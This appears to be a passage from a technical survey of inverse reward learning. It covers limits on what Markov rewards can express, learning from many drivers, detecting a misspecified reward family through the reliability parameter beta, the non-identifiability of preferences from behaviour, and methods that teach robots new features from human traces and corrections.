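Suppose a task has several objectives, and policies are ranked by their expected return on each one. Skalse and Abate proved that if any single Markov reward ranks the policies correctly, then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. So if no weighted sum of the safety and comfort rewards can represent the safety threshold, no other Markov reward on the same states and actions can either. For the same reason, no Markov reward can represent strict priorities among objectives, except in trivial cases.

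A rule for fairness does too. Suppose two people share a household robot, and the robot should rank policies by the return of whoever does worse. Giving each person 4 is then better than giving one of them 10 and the other nothing, whichever of them gets the 10. No weighted sum with positive weights can produce both rankings, because a return of 10 for the person with the larger weight adds more to the sum than returns of 4 for both people. The theorem resembles a result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

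Risk causes a different problem because the right choice can depend on past rewards, which the current state may not record. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe this with a concave utility, one that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of ½√11 ≈ 1.66. But if the person has already collected 100, the certain option has a utility of √105 ≈ 10.247 and the gamble averages ½(√111 + √100) ≈ 10.268, so they should now gamble.

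Skalse and Abate proved that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories the same way can have returns that differ only by a shift and a change of scale. A designer therefore cannot replace the return with its square root by choosing another Markov reward. It may be possible if the environment rules out enough trajectories, for instance if each state can be reached by only one path. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the new reward might not work in other environments.

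Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, a household robot might be required to always be able to return to where it started. Going through a door should then be penalised if the door locks behind the robot, but not if it stays open. If the designer knows the home, an ordinary reward can penalise the doors that lock. But Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment if the task really depends on what the environment makes possible.

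These results concern exact rankings. A family of rewards is well specified if one of its members comes close, so proving that no reward is exactly right does not show that the family is misspecified. The error is large in the table-laying example but small for someone who has already collected 100, where the square root is nearly straight over the range of the gamble. Skalse and Abate leave open how much return an agent can lose by using the best available Markov reward, but they conclude that most reward-learning algorithms will be misspecified in many situations because they fit a single Markov reward.

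### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply to results about history is that the designer can add memory to the state. One yes/no entry for whether there is already a fork on the table is enough for the cutlery, because the reward at the right-hand stop can then depend on it. Someone who likes wine now and then needs a record of how many days have passed since the last glass. For the cautious gambler, the state can include the total G collected so far, and the reward for collecting r more can be

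√(G + r) − √G

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. In general, any reward for complete trajectories is Markov if the state contains the whole history.

Even ten actions with four options each give more than a million possible histories, so Abel and colleagues doubt that general rewards over histories are a reasonable target for learning. A short summary of the history, such as Krishnan and colleagues' list of sub-goals, avoids most of this growth, but somebody has to know what to put in it. The person also has to demonstrate the task after different histories. If every demonstration begins with an empty table, none of them shows what the person would do with a knife already in place.

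For some tasks, adding memory to the state is not enough. "Keep the average collision risk below a limit" concerns all the trips a policy might produce, and a record of one trip does not contain that average. The theorem about weighted sums also applies to the enlarged state, so a reward still cannot express the threshold. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that pursue thresholds and priorities without first turning them into one reward. A designer can use these when the objectives are known, but there is little work on inferring such objectives from behaviour.

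A task that depends on what is possible needs facts about the environment, such as whether a door opens from the other side. The designer has to list these facts in advance, as with the memory entries.

### One reward fitted to many drivers

The demonstrations so far have come from one person, but traffic recordings usually mix many drivers. Suppose half of them merge 20 metres ahead of another car and half merge 20 metres behind it. Let x be the distance ahead, negative for merges behind, and let the learner's reward be a weighted sum of x and x². The fitted noisy-rational model has to match the drivers' averages, 0 for x and 400 for x², so it predicts a bell curve centred on x = 0. Its most likely merge is directly alongside the other car, where none of the drivers merged. A collision feature would discourage this, but it would not reveal which side a particular driver prefers.

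Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, tried to avoid such averages by learning a distribution of costs. They selected 270 recordings from two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States, in which drivers interacted little with others. They used 210 for learning and 60 for testing. Each cost was a weighted sum of squared acceleration, squared jerk and squared deviation from a desired speed based on the road's curvature.

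Using one set of weights for everybody gave an average prediction error of 9.91 metres. Dividing the recordings into three groups by their features, with one set of weights per group, reduced the error to 8.67 metres. Learning weights for each recording separately, then combining those of the 19 recordings most similar to the new one, reduced it to 6.46 metres. Ten students also watched simulated trips, and their descriptions of the driving styles largely agreed with the groups.

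This is good evidence that one set of weights was too restrictive for these recordings, but weaker evidence about differences between people. The method groups trips by their measured features, so it may separate two trips by drivers with identical preferences if the road or traffic differed. The researchers also report the result for the number of neighbours that worked best, so the 6.46 metres may overstate how well the method performs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people's incentives may take forms other than a weighted sum of chosen features. Using different weights for each region of the feature space can partly imitate such a form.

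Even one driver can need several sets of weights. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, recorded one driver following another car in a simulator, 30 times in each of nine scenarios. They fitted separate weights to every three-second segment and then a distribution to those weights. The typical speed error on test trips was 1.43 m/s, compared with 1.88 m/s for an earlier model with a single cost function. The new model also used different features for steady following, unsteady following and free driving, so part of its advantage may come from adapting to the conditions. The comparison does not separate this effect from the benefit of modelling random variation in what the driver wanted.

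Grouping the demonstrations raises the question of how many groups there should be. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, build on a method from 2012 that infers the number along with the rewards. It repeatedly reassigns each trajectory ξ with these probabilities:

P(join group k) ∝ nₖ · P(ξ | wₖ)

P(start a new group) ∝ α · P(ξ | w_new)

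Here nₖ is the number of other trajectories in group k, wₖ is that group's set of reward weights, and w_new is a newly drawn set of weights. Trajectories tend to join large groups whose rewards explain them well, and a larger α makes new groups more likely. After each round of reassignment, the method adjusts every group's weights.

Katupilla and Lakshminath tested the method on a 10 by 10 grid of coloured objects with simulated experts. With two types of expert and ten trajectories from each, it found two groups after 500 rounds and assigned every trajectory correctly. Runs of 300 rounds with the same settings found three groups and scored 0.458 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With three types, the scores were 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another. The paper states that the method found the right number of types in every run, but also that it repeatedly merged two of the three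 types on the second grid. The types often behaved alike. For example, the first grid had no blue objects, so the experts who liked blue could only avoid red.

The method grouped the demonstrations correctly but did not recover the correct rewards. In the test with two types, the average distance between the true and inferred weights was 1.355, slightly worse than the 1.194 of a single reward fitted to everyone. All weight vectors are scaled to length one, so two perpendicular vectors would be 1.414 apart, and the inferred weights therefore pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. Some of this error may be harmless, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. But the experiment includes no human data, and it supports the method much more as a way to sort simulated demonstrations than as a way to find out what each type of person wants.

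The number of types such a method finds also depends on the reward form, which is still linear here. Suppose it receives many trips by the one driver who goes fast on empty roads and slowly beside pedestrians. With a single weight on speed, it would tend to find two types of driver, one who likes speed and one who dislikes it. Before each new trip, it would have to guess which type was driving, even though it can measure whether there are pedestrians. If the reward included the product of speed and the presence of pedestrians, one type would explain all the trips.

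## Telling a wrong form from an inconsistent person

A driver who goes fast on some trips and slowly on others may be following a rule that the reward form cannot express, or may be erratic. The designer has reason to change the form if the driver is following such a rule, but if the driver is erratic, the trips are only weaker evidence about the weights.

### Reading β as a measure of fit

Most methods fix β, the reliability parameter of the noisy-rational model, in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer β from the same data as the weights and use it to measure how well the reward family explains the person. The robot assigns a probability b(w, β) to every combination of weights and reliability, and updates it after each demonstration ξ:

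b′(w, β) ∝ P(ξ | w, β) · b(w, β)

We can see why a missing feature lowers β by adding a third path to the two invented ones in the cup example. This path loops widely around the person's body and then passes over the laptop.

| Path | E | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Around the laptop | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Around the person, over the laptop | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The loop is no better than the straight path on any of the three features, so they give no reason to choose it. The next table shows how probable the person's choice is under two sets of weights, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, 0.6).

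| Person's choice | Larger weight on | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop | Laptop | 38% | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| Around the laptop | Efficiency | 36% | 31% | 0.03% |
| Around the person | Laptop | 26% | 1.5% | Near 0 |
| Around the person | Efficiency | 26% | 1.2% | Near 0 |

If the person goes around the laptop, the right weights and a high β make that choice almost certain. If they go around their own body, raising β makes the choice less probable under any non-negative weights, so the best-fitting β is always the lowest available.

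The robot can therefore flag a problem when the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated paths, because the absolute value of β has no general meaning. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input, or keep planning with its updated beliefs. Continuing to plan has much the same effect as ignoring the input, because a demonstration that fits only a β near zero gives almost no evidence about the weights.

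### Four sets of demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate the cup task to a real robot arm, which used the same three features throughout. The researchers told people what to prioritise, so they knew in each case whether those features could represent it. The robot tested 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Summing over every possible path was impractical, so it compared each demonstration with 1,500 computed paths.

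The robot could measure the cup's distance from the laptop. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the correct weights. The other two came too close. The robot still identified the correct weights from all 12 together, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations.

The robot could not measure how far the cup was from a person's body. When people kept the cup away from themselves, β was low for every set of weights, both for a single demonstration and for all 12 together, so the method worked as intended.

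The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from one such demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and those demonstrations produced low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence was low overall but slightly higher for the laptop explanation. A high β means that some available reward predicts the behaviour well, and a wrong reward can do this whenever a listed feature changes together with the missing one.

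The fourth set concerned closeness to the table, a feature the robot did have. Its formula adds up the distance at every step, so the best path drops straight to the table and stays just above it. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together pointed to the correct weights with a fairly high β.

Bobu and colleagues treat these gradual descents as noisy attempts to minimise the formula. But the participants may have understood "close to the table" differently, or wanted a smooth movement that the efficiency term did not capture. Although the researchers chose the instruction themselves, it is debatable whether the people performed poorly or the formula was wrong. A designer who doesn't know what people are trying to do has even less evidence for deciding between these explanations.

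### Scaling a correction by how well it is explained

People can also teach a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. The robot estimates the path that the push was meant to produce and compares its feature totals with those of the planned path. The usual update is

w′ = w − α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

where α is the step size. The minus sign is there because the weights apply to costs. Suppose a person straightens a tilted cup and accidentally pushes the arm down, so that the total distance to the table falls by 2. With α = 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.2, although the person had no opinion about the height. Bobu and colleagues call this unintended learning.

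Their alternative multiplies the change by p, the probability that the known features explain the correction:

w′ = w − α · p · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

If p is 1, this is the usual update. If p is 0.1, the weight in the example rises by only 0.02, and if p is 0, it does not change. In the full method, p also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

To estimate p, the robot compares the person's push u with u*, the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

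β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is how much they dislike effort. Take a two-dimensional case with λ = 1 in which the robot models only height. Pushing 3 units down and 1 sideways gives ‖u‖² = 10. Pushing 3 units straight down would have been enough, so ‖u*‖² = 9 and β̂ = 1. Pushing 3 down and 4 sideways gives ‖u‖² = 25 and β̂ = 1/16. Height doesn't explain the large sideways effort, so the correction probably concerns something else.

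The researchers then needed to know which values of β̂ to expect when the robot's features could explain a correction. They told 12 more people what to correct, recorded their pushes, and varied which features the robot had. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

In the main study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Each error occurred once with the relevant feature in the robot's cost function and once without it. Participants first watched the desired motion, so they all taught the same objective, and they used both updates without knowing how either worked.

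| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret: gap between the feature totals of the desired and actual motion | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the scaled update (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with the scaled update (p = 0.0025) |

The scaled update therefore reduced harm when the feature was missing and did no detectable harm when it was present, though a study of 12 people could have missed a small effect. The researchers had also estimated the link between β̂ and p from corrections to height and cup angle, the same kinds used in the study, so the link may be weaker for a new kind of feature. The test also cannot detect a missing feature when the person's push exactly follows a known one. If someone presses the cup straight down to keep it below a hanging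 lamp, u equals u*, β̂ is infinite, and the robot learns a general preference for low paths.

Participants noticed less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better for completing the task the way they wanted (p = 0.348) or for understanding how they wanted the task done (p = 0.46). This is unsurprising because a robot that disregards a correction goes back to the plan the person has just objected to. If the cup was tilted and the robot cannot represent tilt, the person has to keep holding the cup upright. Low confidence is more useful as a reason for the robot to stop and ask, but the robot still has to learn the missing feature.

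### Why a richer family gives fewer warnings

A natural response to low confidence is to give the robot many more features from the start. The family of rewards is then more likely to contain the right one, but Bobu and colleagues warn that a wrong one is also more likely to fit the data and hide the missing feature.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose the robot has d irrelevant features, and each one ranks the three cup paths in a random order. The probability that at least one of them ranks the person's path first is

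1 − (2/3)ᵈ

This probability is 33% for one irrelevant feature, 87% for five and 99.97% for 20. With 20, the robot will almost certainly find an explanation for the loop around the person's body, such as a liking for paths near the window. It will then report a high β.

More varied demonstrations reduce the problem because one explanation has to fit them all. If a person demonstrates the task in five kitchens, and the rankings in each kitchen are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 features ranks the person's path first every time is about 8%. The chance that some combination of features fits is higher, because weighted sums can explain choices that no single feature explains. Five demonstrations in the same kitchen would help much less, since the window would still be in the same place.

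Bobu and colleagues tested their method under favourable conditions, with only three features and a simple task. They also acknowledge that low confidence does not show whether the reward family or the noisy-rational model is wrong. If the noisy-rational model is wrong, the robot may have every feature the person cares about and still fail to explain their behaviour, because the person plans in a way the model does not allow for.

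### Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not show whether the reward form is wrong or the person is inconsistent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, habits and limitations. A pair explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

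For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward is. If a person always sends the robot along route B while a laptop stands beside route A, all four of these pairs of planner and reward explain the choice.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best option | Dislikes passing the laptop |
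| Takes the worst option | Likes passing the laptop |
| Takes route B whatever the reward | Indifferent to everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reward learning, which researchers can partly remove by watching a person who acts optimally in many environments. A cautious policy does not solve the problem either. An earlier theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann apply implies that, whatever a completely ignorant agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

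The noisy-rational model has a small version of the same problem. Its probabilities depend only on the product βR, so they stay the same if both β and R change sign. A person who tends to choose what they like is therefore indistinguishable from one who tends to choose what they dislike. Bobu and colleagues rule out the second case by requiring β to be at least zero, which is a very reasonable assumption but one that no demonstration could have established.

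For the same reason, a designer can attribute every surprising path to mistakes in the person's planning if they trust the three cup features, or to a missing feature if they trust the planning, and either explanation can fit all the behaviour there is.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, and "takes the worst option" may sound like a contrived explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They argue as follows:

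1. Any pair that explains the policy can generate it by applying the planner to the reward. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy.
2. The last two pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. They are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and adjusting the planner to match takes only a few lines as well. Every sensible explanation therefore has a mirror image of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

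The lengths depend on the programming language, so these claims hold for languages in which such basic operations are short to write. A language designed for the purpose could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones in step 2. A reasonable explanation has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgement can change after they hear an argument. These are good reasons to expect a long description, but they do not prove the conjecture. The mirror-image result holds without it, because even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest of all, its opposite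 would be about as short.

One objection to this result is that no practical method would consider the possibility that a person always takes the worst option, and Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. People judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often reach the same conclusion, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and propose looking for a minimal set that would let a learner infer the rest from data. Reward inference is therefore still possible, but a learner needs some assumption about how people plan, and the inferred reward can be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

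### Mistakes about the available options

One such assumption is about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

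If the robot could measure only price and quantity, and assumed that people prefer lower prices and more peanuts, the purchase would fit its model poorly and β would fall. A designer might respond to this low confidence by adding a feature for packaging. The robot would then explain the purchase convincingly but incorrectly, because the actual error was about what the shopper saw.

Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in simulated grid worlds with patches of lava and a goal. The simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. The average regret over 24 tests of each kind depended on how the two sets differed. Negative regret means the mistaken assumption happened to help.

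| Best route overall | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Too small | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | Too large | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Partly overlaps the real set | −0.001 |
| Not available to the person | Too large | 0.228 |
| Not available to the person | Partly overlaps the real set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm, but the largest regret in the last row was 24.7. In one such case, the person had only two routes, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. Of the routes that the robot's model treated as available, this was the longest and crossed the most lava. The robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes, when in fact the person disliked both.

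The option sets in these tests were mostly random, so the averages do not show how often real people would cause such errors. A fifth grid world used a more realistic bias: the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot incorrectly inferred that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This mistake alone produced a regret of 0.666.

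Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst case less likely. But it also makes errors harder to detect. The easiest error to notice is a person choosing an option outside the assumed set, and a larger set leaves fewer options outside it. Enlarging the reward family involves a similar trade-off.

### How much a slightly wrong model of behaviour matters

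No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so inverse reward learning can be reliable only if small errors in the model have small effects. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this sensitivity.

The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose inferred reward parameters are badly wrong. The squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters. The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think that a real person's deviations from the model are unlikely to line up with the data in this way.

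Their encouraging theorem limits the average error in the inferred parameters:

E‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here w* is the true set of parameters, ŵ is the inferred one, and D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions in the states the person visits. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the probability of each action to have a single, sufficiently sharp peak as the parameters change. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

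Even when the condition holds, the guarantee may be too loose to use. If the person discounts future rewards by γ* and the model assumes γ̃, their bound on D is

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, the bound is 720. A divergence that large is so extreme that the bound rules out essentially nothing.

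Hong and colleagues' experiments were more reassuring. They simulated people who were impatient, misunderstood how their controls worked or were still learning the task, and the reward error shrank as the human model became more accurate. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. They mixed this imitation with a near-optimal player in different proportions to build a series of human models, and the models closer to the real players gave better estimates of the reward. However, the only unknown part of the reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the test did not show whether a better human model helps when the reward has many unknown parts or its assumed form is wrong.

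*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can still identify the best policies if the person takes the best actions more often than any others in every state, even if the learner has the exact probabilities wrong. To rank all policies correctly, it can tolerate only a wrong value of β.

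This second result suggests that treating β as unknown does little harm when the reward family is right, which is encouraging for the method of Bobu and colleagues. The result also shows how much the method depends on the rest of the noisy-rational model. A systematically impatient person may usually take a suboptimal action, and then even the weaker guarantee fails.

A year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced this test of whether two rewards are equivalent with a measure of how far apart they are. They concluded that very mild errors in the model of the human can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also criticised Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined.

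They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward values. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 greatly changes its values but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Conversely, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for passing the laptop are numerically very close but lead to opposite behaviour. This objection is sound, so a small error under Hong and colleagues' bound does not guarantee good behaviour. Their experiments are still some evidence that ordinary biases do less damage than the worst case allows.

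Almost all of these studies of the human model assume that the right reward is available to the learner.

| Study | What may be wrong | What the study assumes is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues | The reward family | The noisy-rational model, apart from β |
| Freedman and colleagues | The options the person had | The reward family and the noisy-rational model |
| Hong and colleagues | The model of behaviour | The reward family, with one true set of parameters |
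| Skalse and Abate, both papers | The model of behaviour, including the discount factor | The reward family |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | The planner, which may be anything | The learner's complete knowledge of the person's behaviour |

In a home, a person could care about an unlisted feature, fail to notice one of the possible paths and also guide the arm clumsily. All three would lower β.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

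A designer can learn more from which choices the reward model explains poorly than from β alone. Suppose two people each steer the cup away from the laptop in 70% of their choices. A robot whose reward model has only a laptop feature estimates β at about 0.85 for both. The first person cares about the laptop but chooses carelessly. The second cares only about their own body. They sit beside route A and avoid it 90% of the time. The laptop is beside route A in three-quarters of the demonstrations.

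| Laptop's position | First person avoids the laptop | Second person avoids the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Beside route A | 70% | 90% |
| Beside route B | 70% | 10% |
| Overall | 70% | 70% |

Splitting the choices by the laptop's position separates the two people, but only because the robot records where the laptop is. If the laptop stayed beside route A and the second person changed seats, the robot would have no record of the change. The designer could still tell the two people apart by asking each for the same choice several times while everyone stays in the same place. The careless person would often switch routes, while the other would nearly always repeat the same one.

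Repeating a task can rule out random slips but not a consistent bias, which leads to the same choices each time. To detect a bias, the designer can give people more time, more practice or better controls, which changes how well they can plan but not what they want. Many players in the landing game crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity, and practice should reduce that error. Someone who wants hot coffee kept away from their body should still care about that just as much after practice.

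If people are shown two complete paths and still prefer the one that loops around their body, clumsiness and overlooked alternatives cannot be the reason. They do not have to move the arm, and the options they compared are known exactly, as Freedman and colleagues note of this kind of feedback. But watching a path on a screen may not feel the same as having a cup pass close to one's face, so their answer could differ from what they would want in the kitchen.

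The designer can also measure a person's reliability on a task with a known objective. Bobu and colleagues knew the objective in their studies because they had assigned it. Suppose someone follows an assigned objective in 90% of choices, but when acting on their own preferences, they match the robot's best available reward in only 35 of 50. At 90% reliability, we would expect 45 matches, and 35 is almost five standard errors lower. Ordinary carelessness is then an unlikely explanation, provided that the two tasks are equally difficult and the person takes equal care over both.

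Finally, the designer can ask for the person's reasons. The answers are useful but imperfect evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. A stated reason is more convincing if it predicts new choices. If the person says they were protecting their body, the designer can ask them to change seats and see whether their preferred route changes.

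All these tests rely on assumptions about people, for example that practice improves their choices without changing their preferences. A sufficiently strange planner could still produce every result. But it would have to produce choices that look like concern for the body after practice, in explicit comparisons and from a different seat. A designer can reasonably consider that less likely than a feature missing from the reward.

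## Teaching the learner new features

If a robot's reward model cannot account for a person's correction, it may lack a feature, and the designer is rarely there to add one. Several methods let the person supply the missing feature by moving the robot's arm, answering questions, rearranging objects or describing the problem in words.

### Feature traces

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, return to the arm that carries a cup over a laptop. When someone pushes the arm aside, their method works as follows:

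1. The robot estimates β for the push. If β is too low, it asks for feature traces.
2. The person provides the traces. A feature trace is a motion from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.
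3. The robot trains a small neural network φ on the traces. The network turns a state into a value between 0 and 1.
4. The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the original push, uses it to update the new weight, and plans a new path.

People are bad at giving exact numbers for a feature, so the training relies on order. The network's values for two states s and s′ imply a probability that s has more of the feature:

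P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The loss that the training minimises is

L = − Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ log [P(s ≻ s′) · P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers every pair of states in the same trace, with s the earlier one. The second covers pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces, where the two states in each pair should have equal values. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starting or final states, so the network can learn from few motions.

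The order of positions in a trace does not determine how quickly a feature fades. Suppose a trace has three recorded positions, at 0, 5 and 30 cm from the laptop. If the feature's value is 1 at the first position and 0 at the last, the loss is lowest when the middle value is ½, and the same would be true if the middle position were at 25 cm. Other traces may correct the curve, but its shape remains less certain than its direction. The shape matters once the robot has to trade distance from the laptop against efficiency.

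Bobu and colleagues taught six features to a real seven-joint robot arm, then compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 positions. Most of the features learned from ten traces closely matched the intended ones. The exception was a feature that penalised hitting two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. Training on positions and orientations together worked badly because of chance correlations, so the researchers gave the network either positions or orientations for each feature, but not both. A person teaching a robot at home might not know which to choose.

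They also compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, both learners were given two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations (p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations were longer. The true reward was a weighted sum of the features, and both learners assumed such a sum at the last step, so the test does not show how well traces work when features interact.

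In a simulated version, 12 people with technical backgrounds gave ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). The researchers told them which features to teach, so the study tested whether people can convey a feature they already have in mind. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to start with an empty feature list and have the person teach each feature before demonstrating the task. The extended method usually beat the deep baseline, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

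### When a network without features does better

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reached a less favourable result for feature traces. They compared the feature-trace method and a learner with a fixed list of features against their own method, which needs no feature list. Their method trains neural networks to score the path a person shows above slightly distorted copies of it.

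Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks. Each task had two relevant features, the goal and some aspect of how the arm reached it. Every learner received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and the feature-trace method also received ten traces for each missing feature. A later passage of the paper mentions only four interactions for learning the feature. The table shows how Mehta and Losey's network compared after the last correction.

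| Features available | Stay near the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference | Worse than traces, similar to the fixed list | Worse than both |
| Goal only | Better than traces, similar to the fixed list | Better than both | Better than both |
| Neither | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

Part of the disagreement with the 2021 result may come from the baselines. The earlier deep learner used only demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's network also learned from corrections and generated many comparisons from each one, much as a trace does. The quality of the traces probably matters too, since an expert chose the 2021 traces to cover the space well and the simulated people may not have done as well. Each team also tested its own method against the other approach. The top row still shows that a correct feature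 list is worth having, so the practical question is how much effort it takes to get one.

### Asking about a neglected feature

A feature can be on the list and still be poorly taught. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time, and the robot will infer that the distance doesn't matter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this variation to flag features that may be poorly taught. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with simulated demonstrators who did or did not care about that feature. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

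The robot gives each feature its own reliability when it fits the weights:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ Φᵢ(ξ))

βᵢ for the laptop is low in the first demonstrations and high in the new ones, while the other features show the reverse because the person was attending to the laptop the second time. This approach could miss a feature that was never tested in the scene. If the laptop stood in a far corner throughout, its distance might vary little, which would make the feature look well taught.

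In simulation, asking about the detected feature recovered the reward better than asking about random ones. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm under three conditions: receiving no guidance, watching the robot's current best attempt, and hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. Hearing the feature raised the reward score by 0.021, where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test paths. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot.

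This small gain depended on the separate reliabilities. Without them, the score in the explanation condition fell by 0.017. When the researchers applied them in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by telling the robot how to interpret the next demonstrations. The researchers also named the correct feature every time, so the human study did not test whether the robot could find it.

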